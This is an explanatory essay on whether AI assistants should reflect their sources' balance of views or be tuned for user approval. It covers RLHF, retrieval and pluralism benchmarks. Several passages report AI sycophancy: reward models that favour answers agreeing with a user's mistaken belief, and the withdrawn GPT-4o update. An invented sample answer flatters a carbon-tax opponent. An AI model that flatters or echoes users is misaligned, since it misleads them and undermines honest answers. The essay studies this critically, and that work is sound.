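# Should an AI reflect its sources neutrally or be optimised for popularity?

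## Two aims for an AI assistant and where they meet

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini answers questions in ordinary language, drawing on the text it learned from and often on web pages it fetches while answering. These sources disagree on many questions, and the developer has to decide how the assistant should respond. It can report the views in roughly the proportions found in its sources, or it can give the answers that users like best and come back for.

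An assistant with a mirror design reports views in line with a chosen source distribution, whoever is asking. A source distribution is the set of shares in which different views appear in a stated body of sources, such as a hundred newspaper articles or everything in a training set. A promise to mirror "the sources" is vague until someone names them, and people disagree about which ones a neutral assistant should use. An assistant with a popularity design maximises user approval, return visits or market share. Most assistants on the market pursue both aims.

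The case for reflecting sources neutrally starts from the fact that AI now reads them on people's behalf. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, expects people to stop reading news articles directly and rely on AI summaries, and worries that their beliefs will shift as a side effect of some metric the developer was optimising. A page of search results shows that other answers exist, but chatbots tend to give a single answer, according to Consumer Reports' *Consumer Choice on the Internet — and Now the AI Era*, so readers cannot easily see what was left out. Only 15% of US adults told the Pew Research Center in August 2026 that they get news from AI chatbots at least sometimes, but that was up from 9% in 2025, according to Haner (2026), in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*.

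The case for popularity is that an assistant is meant to serve its users, and they often notice when an answer has failed them. However faithful an assistant is to its sources, it can't inform people if they don't enjoy it enough to use it.

### Approval, engagement and market share

"Popular" can refer to user approval, engagement or market share, which do not always rise and fall together. User approval is a user's recorded judgement of an answer, such as a rating, a thumbs-up or a choice between two candidates. Engagement is how much and how often people use the product. Market share is one product's portion of all users, or of all use, among competing products.

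Someone who asks for a tax deadline, gets it in one line and leaves happy shows high approval but almost no engagement. People can also return to an assistant every day without thinking its answers especially good. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) describes a survey of nine countries in which 64% chose faster and easier answers as a main reason for using AI, and only 21% chose more reliable information. Market share can grow with even less approval, since many people see AI answers only because a search engine has placed them above the results.

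Approval is the most important of the three for training because a developer can collect it for each answer, whereas nobody can trace a gain in market share to particular answers.

### The making of an assistant

Developers start with a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. Training software gives the model a passage, has it assign a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every word fragment), and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next word more probable. The software repeats this over an enormous amount of text.

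A base model contains a great deal of knowledge but is nearly useless as an assistant, because it is trained only to continue documents. Lambert's textbook on the later stages of training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta. Given the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model adds George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009.

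This stage serves the mirror aim, although nobody designed it to. If 60% of the passages that open in a certain way go on to praise a policy, the best prediction gives praise a probability of about 60%. There is some evidence that real models behave this way. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) compared the political stances in the training text of three open model families with the stances the models expressed on eight policy issues. The average correlation was 0.88, and most of the base models already showed the pattern.

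That number is high, but each correlation rests on only eight issues and does not establish that the text caused the stances. Correlation also doesn't measure proportions, so a model that exaggerated every lean in its data by the same factor would correlate perfectly. And a base model reflects the amount of text rather than the number of independent sources. Consumer Reports makes this point about phony product reviews, whose conclusions influence a model more when many websites repeat them.

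Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, introduces the other aim. Lambert divides it into three methods. In instruction tuning, the model learns from example answers how to respond to requests. In preference tuning, it learns which answers people like. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it practises on tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics and code. These rewards favour correct answers whether or not people like them. But no program can check whether a policy is a good idea, so preference tuning can have more influence on answers to political questions.

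The main technique in preference tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People, usually paid raters, look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those picks. It gives each answer a score *r*, and in the most common version the gap between two scores fixes the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

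P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two answers with equal scores have an even chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%. In the last step, the assistant writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The assistant therefore learns to give answers that the reward model predicts people will approve of. Real systems also use other signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the company's published rules of behaviour, and whether users like the answers among the things the company considers when choosing reward signals. The developer chooses how much weight each signal gets.

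The typical failure at this stage is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user in ways that make answers less accurate or judgement less sound. Anthropic, which develops Claude, looked for it by checking whether Claude would push back, hold its position when challenged, keep its praise proportionate and speak frankly. The company reports, in a passage quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, with rates of 25% in those about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality.

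*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces this effect of training on human judgements to the reward model. The researchers took factual questions to which a user had attached a wrong belief, generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. That share is alarming for questions with a known right answer, but the corrections scored higher on most prompts, so approval and accuracy coincided more often than not. The bias they describe favours whatever stance the user has signalled rather than one political side, so the same reward model can in principle favour opponents of a policy in one conversation and its supporters in the next.

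A model's training doesn't cover later events, so most assistants also search the web. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, the assistant typically rewrites a question into one or more search queries, may send more specific ones after the first results come back, and ranks results on several factors meant to surface relevant, reliable information. This should serve the mirror aim, since it gives the model actual documents, but a lot depends on the query.

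Oleg Urminsky, a researcher at the University of Chicago's business school, explains in Chicago Booth Review's *Should AI Disagree with You?* (2026) that the wording of a question can slant the answer. People who search for the health benefits of caffeine get pages about benefits, and people who search for the risks get pages about risks, sometimes from the same website. A search for the "health effects" brings a mix. Urminsky's team found that ChatGPT also tended to answer in the direction of the question, then add a short caveat about the other side. The caveat was too little to offset the rest of the answer for readers. But the slant disappeared when Microsoft's Bing turned a question about why nuclear energy is dangerous into a search for its risks and benefits.

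Retrieval can therefore serve either aim, depending on how the developer sets it up. Personalisation pushes it towards popularity. ChatGPT may use saved memories when it rewrites a query, so when a vegan in San Francisco asks for nearby restaurants, it may search for vegan ones, which is plainly what the user wants for dinner. OpenAI gives no political example, but a saved note about someone's politics could narrow a search in the same way.

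Live product tests come last. In an A/B test, a company gives a new version to a small group of users and compares the results with those for the existing version. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between side-by-side answers, and patterns of use. These measure popularity, through both approval and engagement, but not whether an answer matched its sources. A version that reflects its sources well can therefore lose to one that people enjoy more. Favourable user tests helped persuade OpenAI to release the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it withdrew within days as too sycophantic.

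### Reflecting the sources or reflecting the user

It can be very hard to tell from a single conversation whether an assistant is reflecting its sources or its user. Suppose a user hints at an opinion and the assistant replies with five real, accurate citations that all support it. The answer reads like a report on the literature, but it covers only the part that the user already agreed with. Stray argues more generally that accuracy is not enough, because a selection of true facts can still deceive.

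Keeping the sources fixed while changing the person asking can distinguish the two aims. An assistant designed to reflect its sources should give the same account to people with different opinions. If the account shifts with the opinion in the prompt, the assistant is reflecting the user, however good its citations are.

An assistant that agrees with every user can still appear to reflect its sources neutrally when its answers are averaged. Suppose 60 of every 100 users favour a policy and 40 oppose it. The assistant will give 60 favourable answers and 40 hostile ones. If its sources also split 60 to 40, an auditor who adds up the answers will find a perfect match, even though no user learned that the sources were divided.

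### A question about a carbon tax

A carbon tax is a charge on each tonne of carbon dioxide that a fuel or factory emits. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to illustrate a question about values. Whether to favour a carbon tax depends partly on what a person cares about, while whether the climate is changing is a matter of fact.

Suppose that a user mentions being against a carbon tax and then asks whether it is a good idea. The assistant has 100 relevant sources, of which 60 favour the tax and 40 oppose it. (The numbers are invented, to keep the arithmetic easy.) A pure mirror design would answer roughly like this:

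> Of 100 relevant sources, 60 favour a carbon tax and 40 oppose it. Supporters mostly argue that a price on emissions cuts them more cheaply than separate rules for each industry, and that governments can return the money to households. Opponents mostly argue that the tax raises fuel and heating bills, burdens poorer households most and drives factories abroad.

A supporter of the tax would get the same text. Some users will find it evasive because they asked for a judgement, not a count. The count also treats a careful study and a hasty column equally unless someone has decided how to weight them.

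A pure popularity design, if its training data showed that people prefer agreement, would answer more like this:

> You're right to be sceptical. A carbon tax pushes up the price of petrol and heating, and the families with the least money feel it most. Companies can also move production to countries that don't have one. Some economists still like the idea, but your concerns are well founded.

Each claim against the tax here could have come from one of the 40 opposing sources, but the 60 supporting sources get only half a sentence. A supporter would instead get an answer that starts with the cheap emission cuts and mentions heating bills only in passing.

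The second answer depends on the assumption that users reward agreement. If opponents of the tax gave their highest ratings to the balanced version, the popularity design would produce that version too. Such a preference is plausible for some topics. People looking up caffeine told Urminsky's team that they wanted to understand its effects better, not to have their views reinforced. Urminsky expects quite different answers on hot-button political issues. For a question like the height of the Eiffel Tower, the most faithful answer is presumably also the best liked. The carbon tax is harder because the user has already taken a side and most of the sources support the other.

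## Which distribution of views a neutral AI should reflect

The carbon tax example left out who picked the assistant's 100 sources, 60 of which favoured the tax. A different selection could have split differently, and a mirror design would have reported that split just as faithfully. A mirror design therefore needs a target distribution of views for its answers to match.

A neutral AI could plausibly reflect at least five things: everything on the web, the opinions of a population, the opinions of experts, reliable published sources weighted by prominence, or equal space for each side. The table applies each to the question of whether a carbon tax is a good idea. All the shares are hypothetical, and the fourth row keeps the 60 to 40 split from the earlier example.

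| Target | Favour | Oppose | What a "neutral" answer would convey |
|---|---|---|---|
| All web text | 40% | 60% | Most writing about a carbon tax is hostile, usually because of fuel prices. |
| Adults in one country | 50% | 35% | Half of adults favour the tax, about a third oppose it and the rest are undecided. |
| Economists | 85% | 15% | Economists overwhelmingly favour the tax as a cheap way to cut emissions. |
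| Reliable sources, by prominence | 60% | 40% | Both cases are serious, and the case for the tax gets somewhat more space. |
| Equal space | 50% | 50% | Each side gets one paragraph, with no hint of which has more support. |

An opponent of the tax would learn from the first answer that most writers agree with them and from the third that most economists don't, and both answers would be accurate.

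### Choosing a target

By default, a base model roughly reflects the distribution of views in web text, which is the hardest target to defend. People who write more get more weight, so someone who posts every day outweighs a thousand people who never post. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Reddit, whose users are very unlike the wider population. The main attraction of using web text is that developers don't have to decide whose opinion counts, although they still decide which pages to collect.

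A population target counts each person's view equally, but someone has to choose the population. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) ask in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* whom a general assistant like ChatGPT should represent, and have no ready answer. They add that for many open-ended questions there may be no data on how often people would give each response. Polls are also poor evidence of how well a policy such as a carbon tax works.

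Experts are a better guide to the facts of their subject than to the value judgments it involves. Economists can estimate how far a tax would cut emissions and who would pay for it, but they have no special authority on how much a poor household's heating bill should count against those cuts. The choice of profession also matters, since a panel of specialists in household poverty might split differently from a panel of economists.

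Wikipedia's editors have worked on this problem for more than two decades. An early version of the site's neutral point of view policy required them to present competing views in proportion to their support among experts or "among the concerned parties". Those two standards can give very different proportions. In the table, economists split 85 to 15 and the public 50 to 35. The current policy instead uses a view's prominence in reliable published sources, regardless of its support among the general public. Editors call this principle due weight. A minority view gets less space than the majority view, and the view of a tiny minority usually gets none outside articles about that view.

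Giving views their due weight depends on having a good list of reliable sources. In *Revive the original neutrality policy*, Wikipedia co-founder Larry Sanger objects that people with different worldviews disagree about which sources are reliable, so settling the list in advance biases the whole encyclopedia. As one example, he writes that editors banned the theory that COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory from some articles, or labelled it a conspiracy theory, and that mainstream scientists were discussing it by 2021. If so, the problem was that editors were slow to follow their own rule, not that the rule was bad.

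Sanger wants articles to take no side on divisive topics, even when one side dominates universities and the press. But he accepts that an encyclopedia can't include every view, because there are many cranks in the world, and somebody would still have to decide who they are. His proposal would make more views acceptable, but an AI developer who adopted it would face the same arguments about which views to exclude.

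Giving each side equal space avoids the need to count supporters, and users can easily check it. But someone still has to decide how many sides there are. Two paragraphs would be too few for climate policy, where some people want a carbon tax with the revenue returned to households, some want the revenue spent on railways, some prefer regulation and some want no climate policy at all.

### Settled facts and contested values

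Giving views equal space also risks false balance, which means presenting them as equally supported by the evidence or the sources when they are not. Suppose a user asks whether the climate is changing and gets one paragraph from each side. Even if every claim were correctly attributed, the user would come away thinking that scientists are evenly split.

Reporting proportions can prevent this, but only if the assistant reflects a suitable distribution of views. If 30% of the public doubted that the climate was changing, an assistant matched to public opinion would give that doubt substantial weight in an answer about physics. On a settled question of fact, it makes more sense for the assistant to state the answer. It can add, as a fact about public opinion, that 30% of people disagree.

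Contested values need different treatment. Even if 85% of economists favour a carbon tax, that doesn't settle whether a country should have one, and an assistant that treated the matter as closed would make the opposite mistake. Sanger complains that people who invoke false balance pick winners regardless of how common each view is in the population. He has a point about values, but his complaint is much weaker on factual questions, because the number of people who believe something is poor evidence that it is true.

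Many practical questions mix the two, so one answer may need several targets. For the carbon tax, the assistant could rely on research for the likely fall in emissions, on economists for the cost compared with other policies, and on polls for whether voters would accept it.

Sorensen and colleagues define a correct answer as one that somebody can conclusively verify, or that an overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would accept. A reasonable answer is one that some evidence supports without proving it, or that large parts of the population would accept. Because popular acceptance is enough, a false belief held by a third of the public would count as reasonable unless the developer added a rule to exclude it. The researchers allow for extra restrictions, and they warn that a badly drawn set of reasonable answers could produce false balance. One remedy they suggest is to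 show how much support each answer has, though they note that language models struggled to do this.

### Drawing one view or reporting them all

The same researchers distinguish three ways in which an AI can be pluralistic, that is, able to represent different values and perspectives.

Overton pluralism means that a single answer sets out all the reasonable views on a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time.

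Steerable pluralism means the model can answer faithfully from a perspective someone specifies, such as that of a trade unionist or a libertarian. The developer has to decide which perspectives to allow.

Distributional pluralism means that the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. For a question *x*, a population *G* and every possible answer *y*:

P_model(y | x) = P_G(y | x)

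The left side is the probability that the model gives answer *y*, and the right side is the share of the population that would give it.

If 100 people separately asked a model with perfect distributional pluralism about the carbon tax, and its target were the adult population in the table, about 50 would get an endorsement, 35 a rejection and 15 an expression of indecision. This would satisfy the formula, but none of the 100 would learn from the answer that opinion is divided. Even someone who asked twice would have about a 40% chance of getting the same position both times.

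An answer that reports the proportions gives all 100 people every view and its share. Random draws are useful to a researcher who wants to simulate a survey, with each run of the model standing in for one respondent, but they are a strange way to inform anyone. Overton pluralism is better because everyone gets the full range of views, but it doesn't require the answer to include how common each view is, and a mirror design needs both.

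This difference affects how worrying one side effect of post-training seems. Sorensen and colleagues present evidence that standard methods reduce distributional pluralism, so that a tuned model gives less varied answers than its base model. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2025) gives a less worrying explanation. It attributes most of the apparent loss to tuned models leaving out irrelevant and unhelpful material and combining into one longer answer the information that a base model would spread over several. Each answer can therefore contain more variety, even if the answers differ less from one another.

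### How well models match public opinion

Researchers usually test the match with multiple-choice survey questions. They can measure a model's distribution of opinion by looking at the probability it assigns to each option when it answers, or by asking it what percentage of a group would choose each option.

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, compared the two methods on the World Values Survey, which covers 66 countries and regions. They told three open models to respond as a typical member of each country and scored the match with the real answers from 0 to 1:

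score = 1 − W / (N − 1), averaged over the questions

*N* is the number of options on the scale, and *W* is the average number of steps answers would have to move along it to turn one distribution into the other. The percentages the models stated scored 0.84 to 0.88, while the probabilities behind their own answers scored 0.77 to 0.80.

Those scores are less impressive than they sound. Suppose half of a country chooses "somewhat agree" on a four-point scale, the other half chooses "somewhat disagree", and a model always chooses "somewhat agree". Half the model's answers would have to move one step to match the country's, so *W* is 0.5 and the score is 1 − 0.5/3, or about 0.83. This model would never express the opinion of half the country, but it would still beat the average scores that all three models got for their own answers.

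Liu and colleagues found that the models' own answers were concentrated on far fewer options than people's were. The two methods gave different most likely answers on 37% of the questions. A model can therefore estimate roughly how a country is divided and still answer as though its people agreed. This is fairly encouraging for a mirror design, because reporting proportions depends on the information a model has learned. But these estimates are patchy. Across six models and three other sets of questions, about 29% of the stated distribution would have had to move to different options to match the human answers.

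A model can also score well by accident. When Liu and colleagues did not instruct OLMo-3.1-32B to represent a country, Mongolia was the second-closest match to the percentages it stated, out of 66 countries and regions, though the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers were spread almost evenly across the options, and a model that guesses an even spread will match any country with answers like that.

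Other results fit better with what one would expect from training on mostly English text. According to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), earlier research found the best matches with the United States, Chile and Northern Ireland, and the worst with Egypt, Myanmar, Libya and Bangladesh. Asking in the country's own language helped only modestly. Matching recorded answers exactly is harder still. In *AlignSurvey* (2025), GPT-4o got 33% of answers right on the General Social Survey, a long-running study of US attitudes, and worked examples raised that by only about one percentage point.

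A model may not have a single distribution of views to measure. Trhlik and colleagues had five models make more than 1.2 million choices between pairs of options, sometimes with no context and sometimes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Some of the choices ranked 15 countries on traits such as how interesting their culture is. In 77% of the combinations of country and trait, the country's rank differed significantly between at least two of the settings. So even if a model's answers to survey questions without context match a chosen distribution of views, its news summaries may not.

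### How many viewpoints one answer covers

Survey questions can't show whether a written answer fairly covers the range of opinion. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested written answers by asking people whether they felt represented. The 1,208 participants resembled the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and party. Of the 60 questions, 15 were about politics and 45 were about other matters of value, such as religion, work and family.

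Each participant took three questions. For each one they wrote a short opinion of their own, rated how well the answers from eight models represented it, on a scale from 1 to 5, and voted on at least ten opinions by other participants. The researchers used the votes to sort people into groups with a shared viewpoint. They counted a viewpoint as covered if its group gave the answer an average rating of at least 4:

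coverage = viewpoints covered / all viewpoints found

On gun control, the votes produced six viewpoints. An answer that covers two of them has a coverage score of 0.33. A second version of the score weights each view by its popularity, so the same answer scores 0.66 if 61% of participants hold one of the two views and 5% hold the other.

The eight models had an average coverage of 0.39 and an average weighted score of 0.48. DeepSeek V3 scored highest on both. The best answers from all eight models together covered only 69% of the viewpoints. Answers that satisfied only the largest group on each question would have had a weighted score of 0.52, higher than seven of the eight models.

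The models fell short on the question on climate policy, for example, where participants formed four groups. Three models satisfied none of the groups, four satisfied only a group with about 5% of the participants, and OpenAI's o4-mini satisfied only the group with about 80%.

These results probably understate how many views the answers mentioned, because people can find their opinion in an answer and still give it a 3 if they dislike the wording. Also, about 60 people took each question, and one question produced 19 viewpoints, so some "viewpoints" belonged to only one or two people. The unweighted score counts missing one of these as much as missing the majority view, so the weighted score is fairer.

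Another weakness of coverage is that it rewards answers for including more views. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore pairs it with validity, the share of the views in an answer that people really support or consider defensible. An answer that listed every position anyone could invent would have full coverage but very low validity. Stray and colleagues add that including one group's perspective can lower another group's approval, and that longer answers are harder to read.

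People also don't necessarily see broad coverage as neutral. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their coverage scores with an earlier study in which people judged the political slant of the same models' answers. Models with higher coverage tended to seem more slanted (the correlation between coverage and perceived neutrality was −0.41). The comparison included only seven models and 15 questions, so chance could easily explain the correlation, but the result doesn't support the idea that broad coverage and perceived neutrality go together.

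The team also used an AI judge to estimate coverage on the political questions for models released later in 2025. GPT-5.1 scored 0.33 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.19, compared with 0.36 for o4-mini. These estimates are a rough guide at best, because the judge had greatly overrated one of the original eight models and all of the models here are now at least a year old.

### Whether neutrality is possible at all

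*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that no choice of target or training method can make an AI fully neutral, meaning that it doesn't favour some political viewpoints over others. Neutrality rests on values such as tolerance, so it favours people who hold those values. A moderate answer still takes a position, and staying silent helps whichever side is stronger. Nobody can verify that an act was neutral, because its consequences are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hidden.

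They also describe some technical obstacles. Training data and human raters introduce biases. Because a model's answers vary at random, it can be neutral on average but slanted in a particular conversation.

These arguments work well against an AI that supposedly has no standpoint, but they are weaker against a mirror design. An assistant can report a 60 to 40 split without placing itself in the political centre, and an auditor can compare the report with the sources without knowing what the developer intended. Wikipedia's early policy contains a similar reply. Its editors try to describe disputes without joining them, and whether they can do so in a way that the opposing sides accept is an empirical question. The argument about values still applies, because preferring economists to the public, or either of them to web text, is a judgement that counting views cannot settle.

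Fisher and colleagues don't want developers to give up. They borrow from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose eight ways to approximate it:

- In a single answer, an AI can refuse, sidestep the question, set out all reasonable views, or label its own bias.
- Across all its answers, it can treat every user alike ("uniform neutrality"), match each user's own bias ("reflective neutrality"), or come with public documentation of its leanings.
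- Across the whole market, many systems with different leanings can balance one another.

Each option has drawbacks. Refusing to answer can withhold information people need, for example about their rights. Setting out every view can overwhelm readers and create false balance. Labelling a bias does not stop it from influencing people.

Two items on this list, uniform neutrality and reflective neutrality, are opposites. Uniform neutrality gives a supporter and an opponent of the carbon tax the same account, which is what a mirror design must do. Models don't reliably do this. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* reports that answers cover fewer views once a user reveals a belief. Reflective neutrality gives each person an account that leans their way, which is what a popularity design produces if users reward agreement. If both count as approximations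 of neutrality, a developer can't choose the more neutral one until somebody has specified what the answers should approximate.

Fisher and colleagues also tested models in practice and found that GPT-4o set out several views in 99.3% of its answers to questions of political opinion, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side in about 21%. GPT-4o labelled the answers, and a human check of a small sample found only 75% agreement with its labels. Still, taken with the low coverage scores, these results suggest that it is much harder to leave most groups feeling represented than to mention more than one view.

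Another objection is to matching a distribution at all. Stray and colleagues point out that researchers who compare models with the distribution of human opinion don't argue that this distribution is neutral. In a country where 80% of people opposed votes for women, a model that matched this distribution perfectly would argue against women's suffrage in four conversations out of five. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest limiting the model to reasonable answers. Stray and colleagues prefer to look for maximum equal approval, the answer that opposing sides approve of equally and as highly as possible, but someone must still decide who the sides are.

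The objection is much more damaging to drawing views than to reporting them. That 80% of a country opposes women's suffrage can be true however unjust the opinion is, and a reader can learn it without concluding that the majority is right. The danger comes when an answer leaves out whose opinion it is counting, so that popularity passes for the strength of a case. A mirror design can guard against this by naming its targets and keeping them apart. With the imaginary shares from the table, an answer about the carbon tax might read:

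> Most economists (85%) favour a carbon tax, mainly because it cuts emissions cheaply. The public is more divided, with 50% of adults in favour, 35% against and 15% undecided. Supporters argue that governments can return the money to households. Opponents argue that fuel and heating bills will rise straight away and that the refunds may never come. Economists can estimate those costs, but how much they should matter is a question of values.

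## How views are lost between the sources and the answer

Choosing a target doesn't guarantee that an assistant will match it. An assistant that searches the web or a private collection usually reads and summarises only a handful of the relevant documents. The balance of views in that handful can be very different from the balance in the whole collection, even if nobody has tried to please the user.

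In retrieval-augmented generation, search software ranks documents by how closely they match the query and passes the top few to a language model, which writes an answer from them, usually with citations. Views can go missing at each step.

### Ranking by similarity

Most of these systems use an embedding model, which converts a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software converts the query the same way and ranks the documents by how similar their lists are to the query's. This ranking doesn't account for how common an opinion is.

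That works well for a question with one right answer, such as the US corporate tax rate. It works less well for what small business owners think of tax policy, an example from Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues (2026) in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions*. They looked at 36 major benchmarks for retrieval-based systems and found only one that tested whether a system could summarise a range of opinions. The usual way to reduce repetitive results is to penalise documents that resemble each other, but this can remove an opposing view, because two documents on opposite sides of an argument often share most of their vocabulary.

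*WARP* (Thakur, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) describes a hotel where 60% of reviewers are satisfied and 40% complain about noise. Similarity search over-represents the satisfied majority in the summary. Every claim in it comes from a real review, so a reader who checks the citations finds nothing wrong but doesn't learn that 40% of reviewers complained about noise.

Some of this is chance. If similarity had nothing to do with opinion, about 8% of random sets of five reviews from this hotel would contain no complaints, and about a third would contain at most one. Those errors would even out over many questions. The bigger problem is that wording and opinion are related. A query about comfortable rooms is closer to reviews that praise comfortable rooms than to reviews about the nightclub next door, so the same guests' views can be left out every time.

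Having different people ask a question in the same words won't reveal this fault, because someone who loves the hotel and someone who hates it will get the same skewed answer.

People who disagree often word their queries differently. For *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 3,723 pairs of news queries. Each pair had a left-leaning and a right-leaning query about the same aspect of the same story. In one pair about a higher minimum wage, the left-leaning query asked how it would benefit low-income workers and the right-leaning one asked how many jobs would be lost. The collection held about 17,000 articles, half from the left and half from the right. All six retrieval methods returned more articles that matched the query's lean, and did so again with about 2,500 real questions from Reddit. Users would find this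 hard to distinguish from sycophancy, but the methods only measured how similar each article was to the query.

Retrieval can also miss views when there are few to find. *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives* (2024) introduced *BERDS*, a benchmark of debate and survey questions with an average of two or three perspectives each. Agrawal and colleagues report that retrievers found all the perspectives in only 40% of cases.

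The language model can't do much to correct a poor selection of sources. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, sent 10,000 questions to Reddit Answers, which summarises discussions on Reddit, and repeated each one three times. For questions from large communities, two runs that retrieved identical sources gave nearly identical text 90% of the time. When the sources differed, only one of 8,657 pairs had nearly identical text. So almost all the variation between runs came from retrieval.

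The same audit found that popularity had a less obvious effect on which posts and comments Reddit Answers used. The researchers had based each question on a real Reddit post, so they knew of at least one relevant source. Reddit Answers was more likely to find that post if it had more votes. It also strongly favoured comments that were already prominent within discussions. This is a bias towards what earlier readers liked, regardless of what the person asking would prefer.

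### Measuring the loss

Wasserstein-1 distance, the *W* in Liu and colleagues' comparison of models with national surveys, can also measure how far a selection has drifted from its sources. Here it is the smallest average distance that the selected opinions would have to move to match the full set. Thakur and colleagues apply it to seven scores, from −30 for strongly negative to +30 for strongly positive, spaced 10 points apart:

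W₁(P, Q) = Σ |F_P(s) − F_Q(s)| × 10

*P* and *Q* are the two distributions, and F_P(s) is the share of documents in *P* that score *s* or lower. The sum runs over every score except the highest, where both shares are 100%.

Suppose that the hotel's satisfied reviews all score +20 and its complaints all score −20. The full set of reviews splits 60/40, but the retrieved ones split 90/10. To correct the selection, 30% of it would have to move 40 points, from +20 to −20:

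W₁ = 0.3 × 40 = 12

The longer formula gives the same answer. At each of the scores −20, −10, 0 and +10, the share of reviews at or below that score is 40% in the full set and 10% in the selection. The gap is therefore 0.3 at four scores spaced 10 apart, which gives 4 × 0.3 × 10 = 12.

This distance depends on how much people disagree. If the 40% had been mildly pleased, with a score of +10, the same 90/10 selection would be off by only 0.3 × 10 = 3. A measure that treats opinions as unordered categories would give both mistakes the same value, even though hiding the unhappy guests is worse.

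### Selecting documents to match the sources

The WARP method, which Thakur and colleagues at Amazon published in August 2026, tries to make this distance as small as possible before the language model starts writing. It works as follows:

1. Before anyone asks a question, a language model reads each document, lists the things it gives an opinion about, such as a hotel's pool, and scores each opinion on the seven-point scale.
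2. The software works out the share of documents at each score for every topic. These shares become the target.
3. When a question arrives, ordinary similarity search returns 200 candidates.
4. An optional step looks for missing opinions. If there are too few negative documents, for example, the software searches again for the biggest complaints.
5. The software chooses 20 documents one at a time. It always adds the on-topic document that brings the selection closest to the target, and uses relevance to break ties.
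6. A language model writes an answer from the chosen documents.

With the 60/40 hotel, step 5 would first choose a satisfied review, because one satisfied review is 16 points from the target and one complaint is 24 points away. It would then alternate between complaints and satisfied reviews. After five choices, the split is three satisfied reviews to two complaints, and the distance is zero.

When a topic has few documents, a second version of the method considers all 200 candidates, on-topic or not, and weighs each one's relevance against how much it would improve the balance.

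The researchers tested WARP against five baselines on about 8,000 posts from Amazon's seller forums, 14,000 Yelp hotel reviews and 13,000 car reviews from the OpinRank collection, using 156 questions in all. The table shows the average distance from the target, so lower is better.

| Method | Seller forums | Hotels | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain similarity search | 10.33 | 13.60 | 13.33 |
| Penalise similar documents (MMR) | 10.31 | 8.67 | 9.64 |
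| Penalise similar opinions (OpinionMMR) | 10.44 | 8.59 | 10.02 |
| Spread opinions as widely as possible (DPP) | 11.69 | 5.63 | 7.38 |
| Match the target, ignoring the order of opinions | 8.87 | 3.00 | 4.54 |
| WARP, on-topic documents only | 8.84 | 2.76 | 4.14 |
| WARP, all candidates | 5.86 | 4.02 | 3.41 |

The versions the researchers recommend for each collection reduced the error by 43% on the seller forums, 80% on hotels and 69% on cars, compared with plain similarity search. The optional second search increased the reduction on hotels to 89%.

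Balancing opinions accounts for only part of these big improvements. Only 40% of the documents that plain search returned for hotels were about the right topic, and removing the others cut the error from 13.60 to 7.38 before any balancing. The 43% for the seller forums is even less convincing, because fewer than half of the selected documents were about the topic in the question. An off-topic post can have the right score even though the reader learns nothing about the topic from it.

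Using Wasserstein distance also mattered less than having a target. On hotels, a method that used the same target but ignored the order of opinions had an error of 3.00, compared with 2.76 for WARP.

The same machine-written labels set the target and scored the result, so the test may have been circular. To check, the researchers rebuilt the hotel targets from reviewers' star ratings. Even under worst-case assumptions, WARP's error was at least 47% lower than plain search's.

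It is less clear whether readers would notice. Five language models, not people, compared answers written from five documents each. Answers from the on-topic version of WARP beat those from plain search on 51 questions, lost on 8 and tied on 97, so they won 86% of the decided comparisons but only a third of the total. The method that spreads opinions widely did slightly better against plain search, with 54 wins and 7 losses. WARP did better than that method only when the judges were told to reward correct proportions, which a mirror design needs.

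An earlier system from the same group has some support from human evaluation. Agrawal and colleagues added opinion labels to the seller forum posts before indexing them, and five people comparing 48 pairs of answers preferred the version with labels 79% of the time. The retrieved posts covered a wider range of sentiment, but they came from sellers with a narrower range of business sizes.

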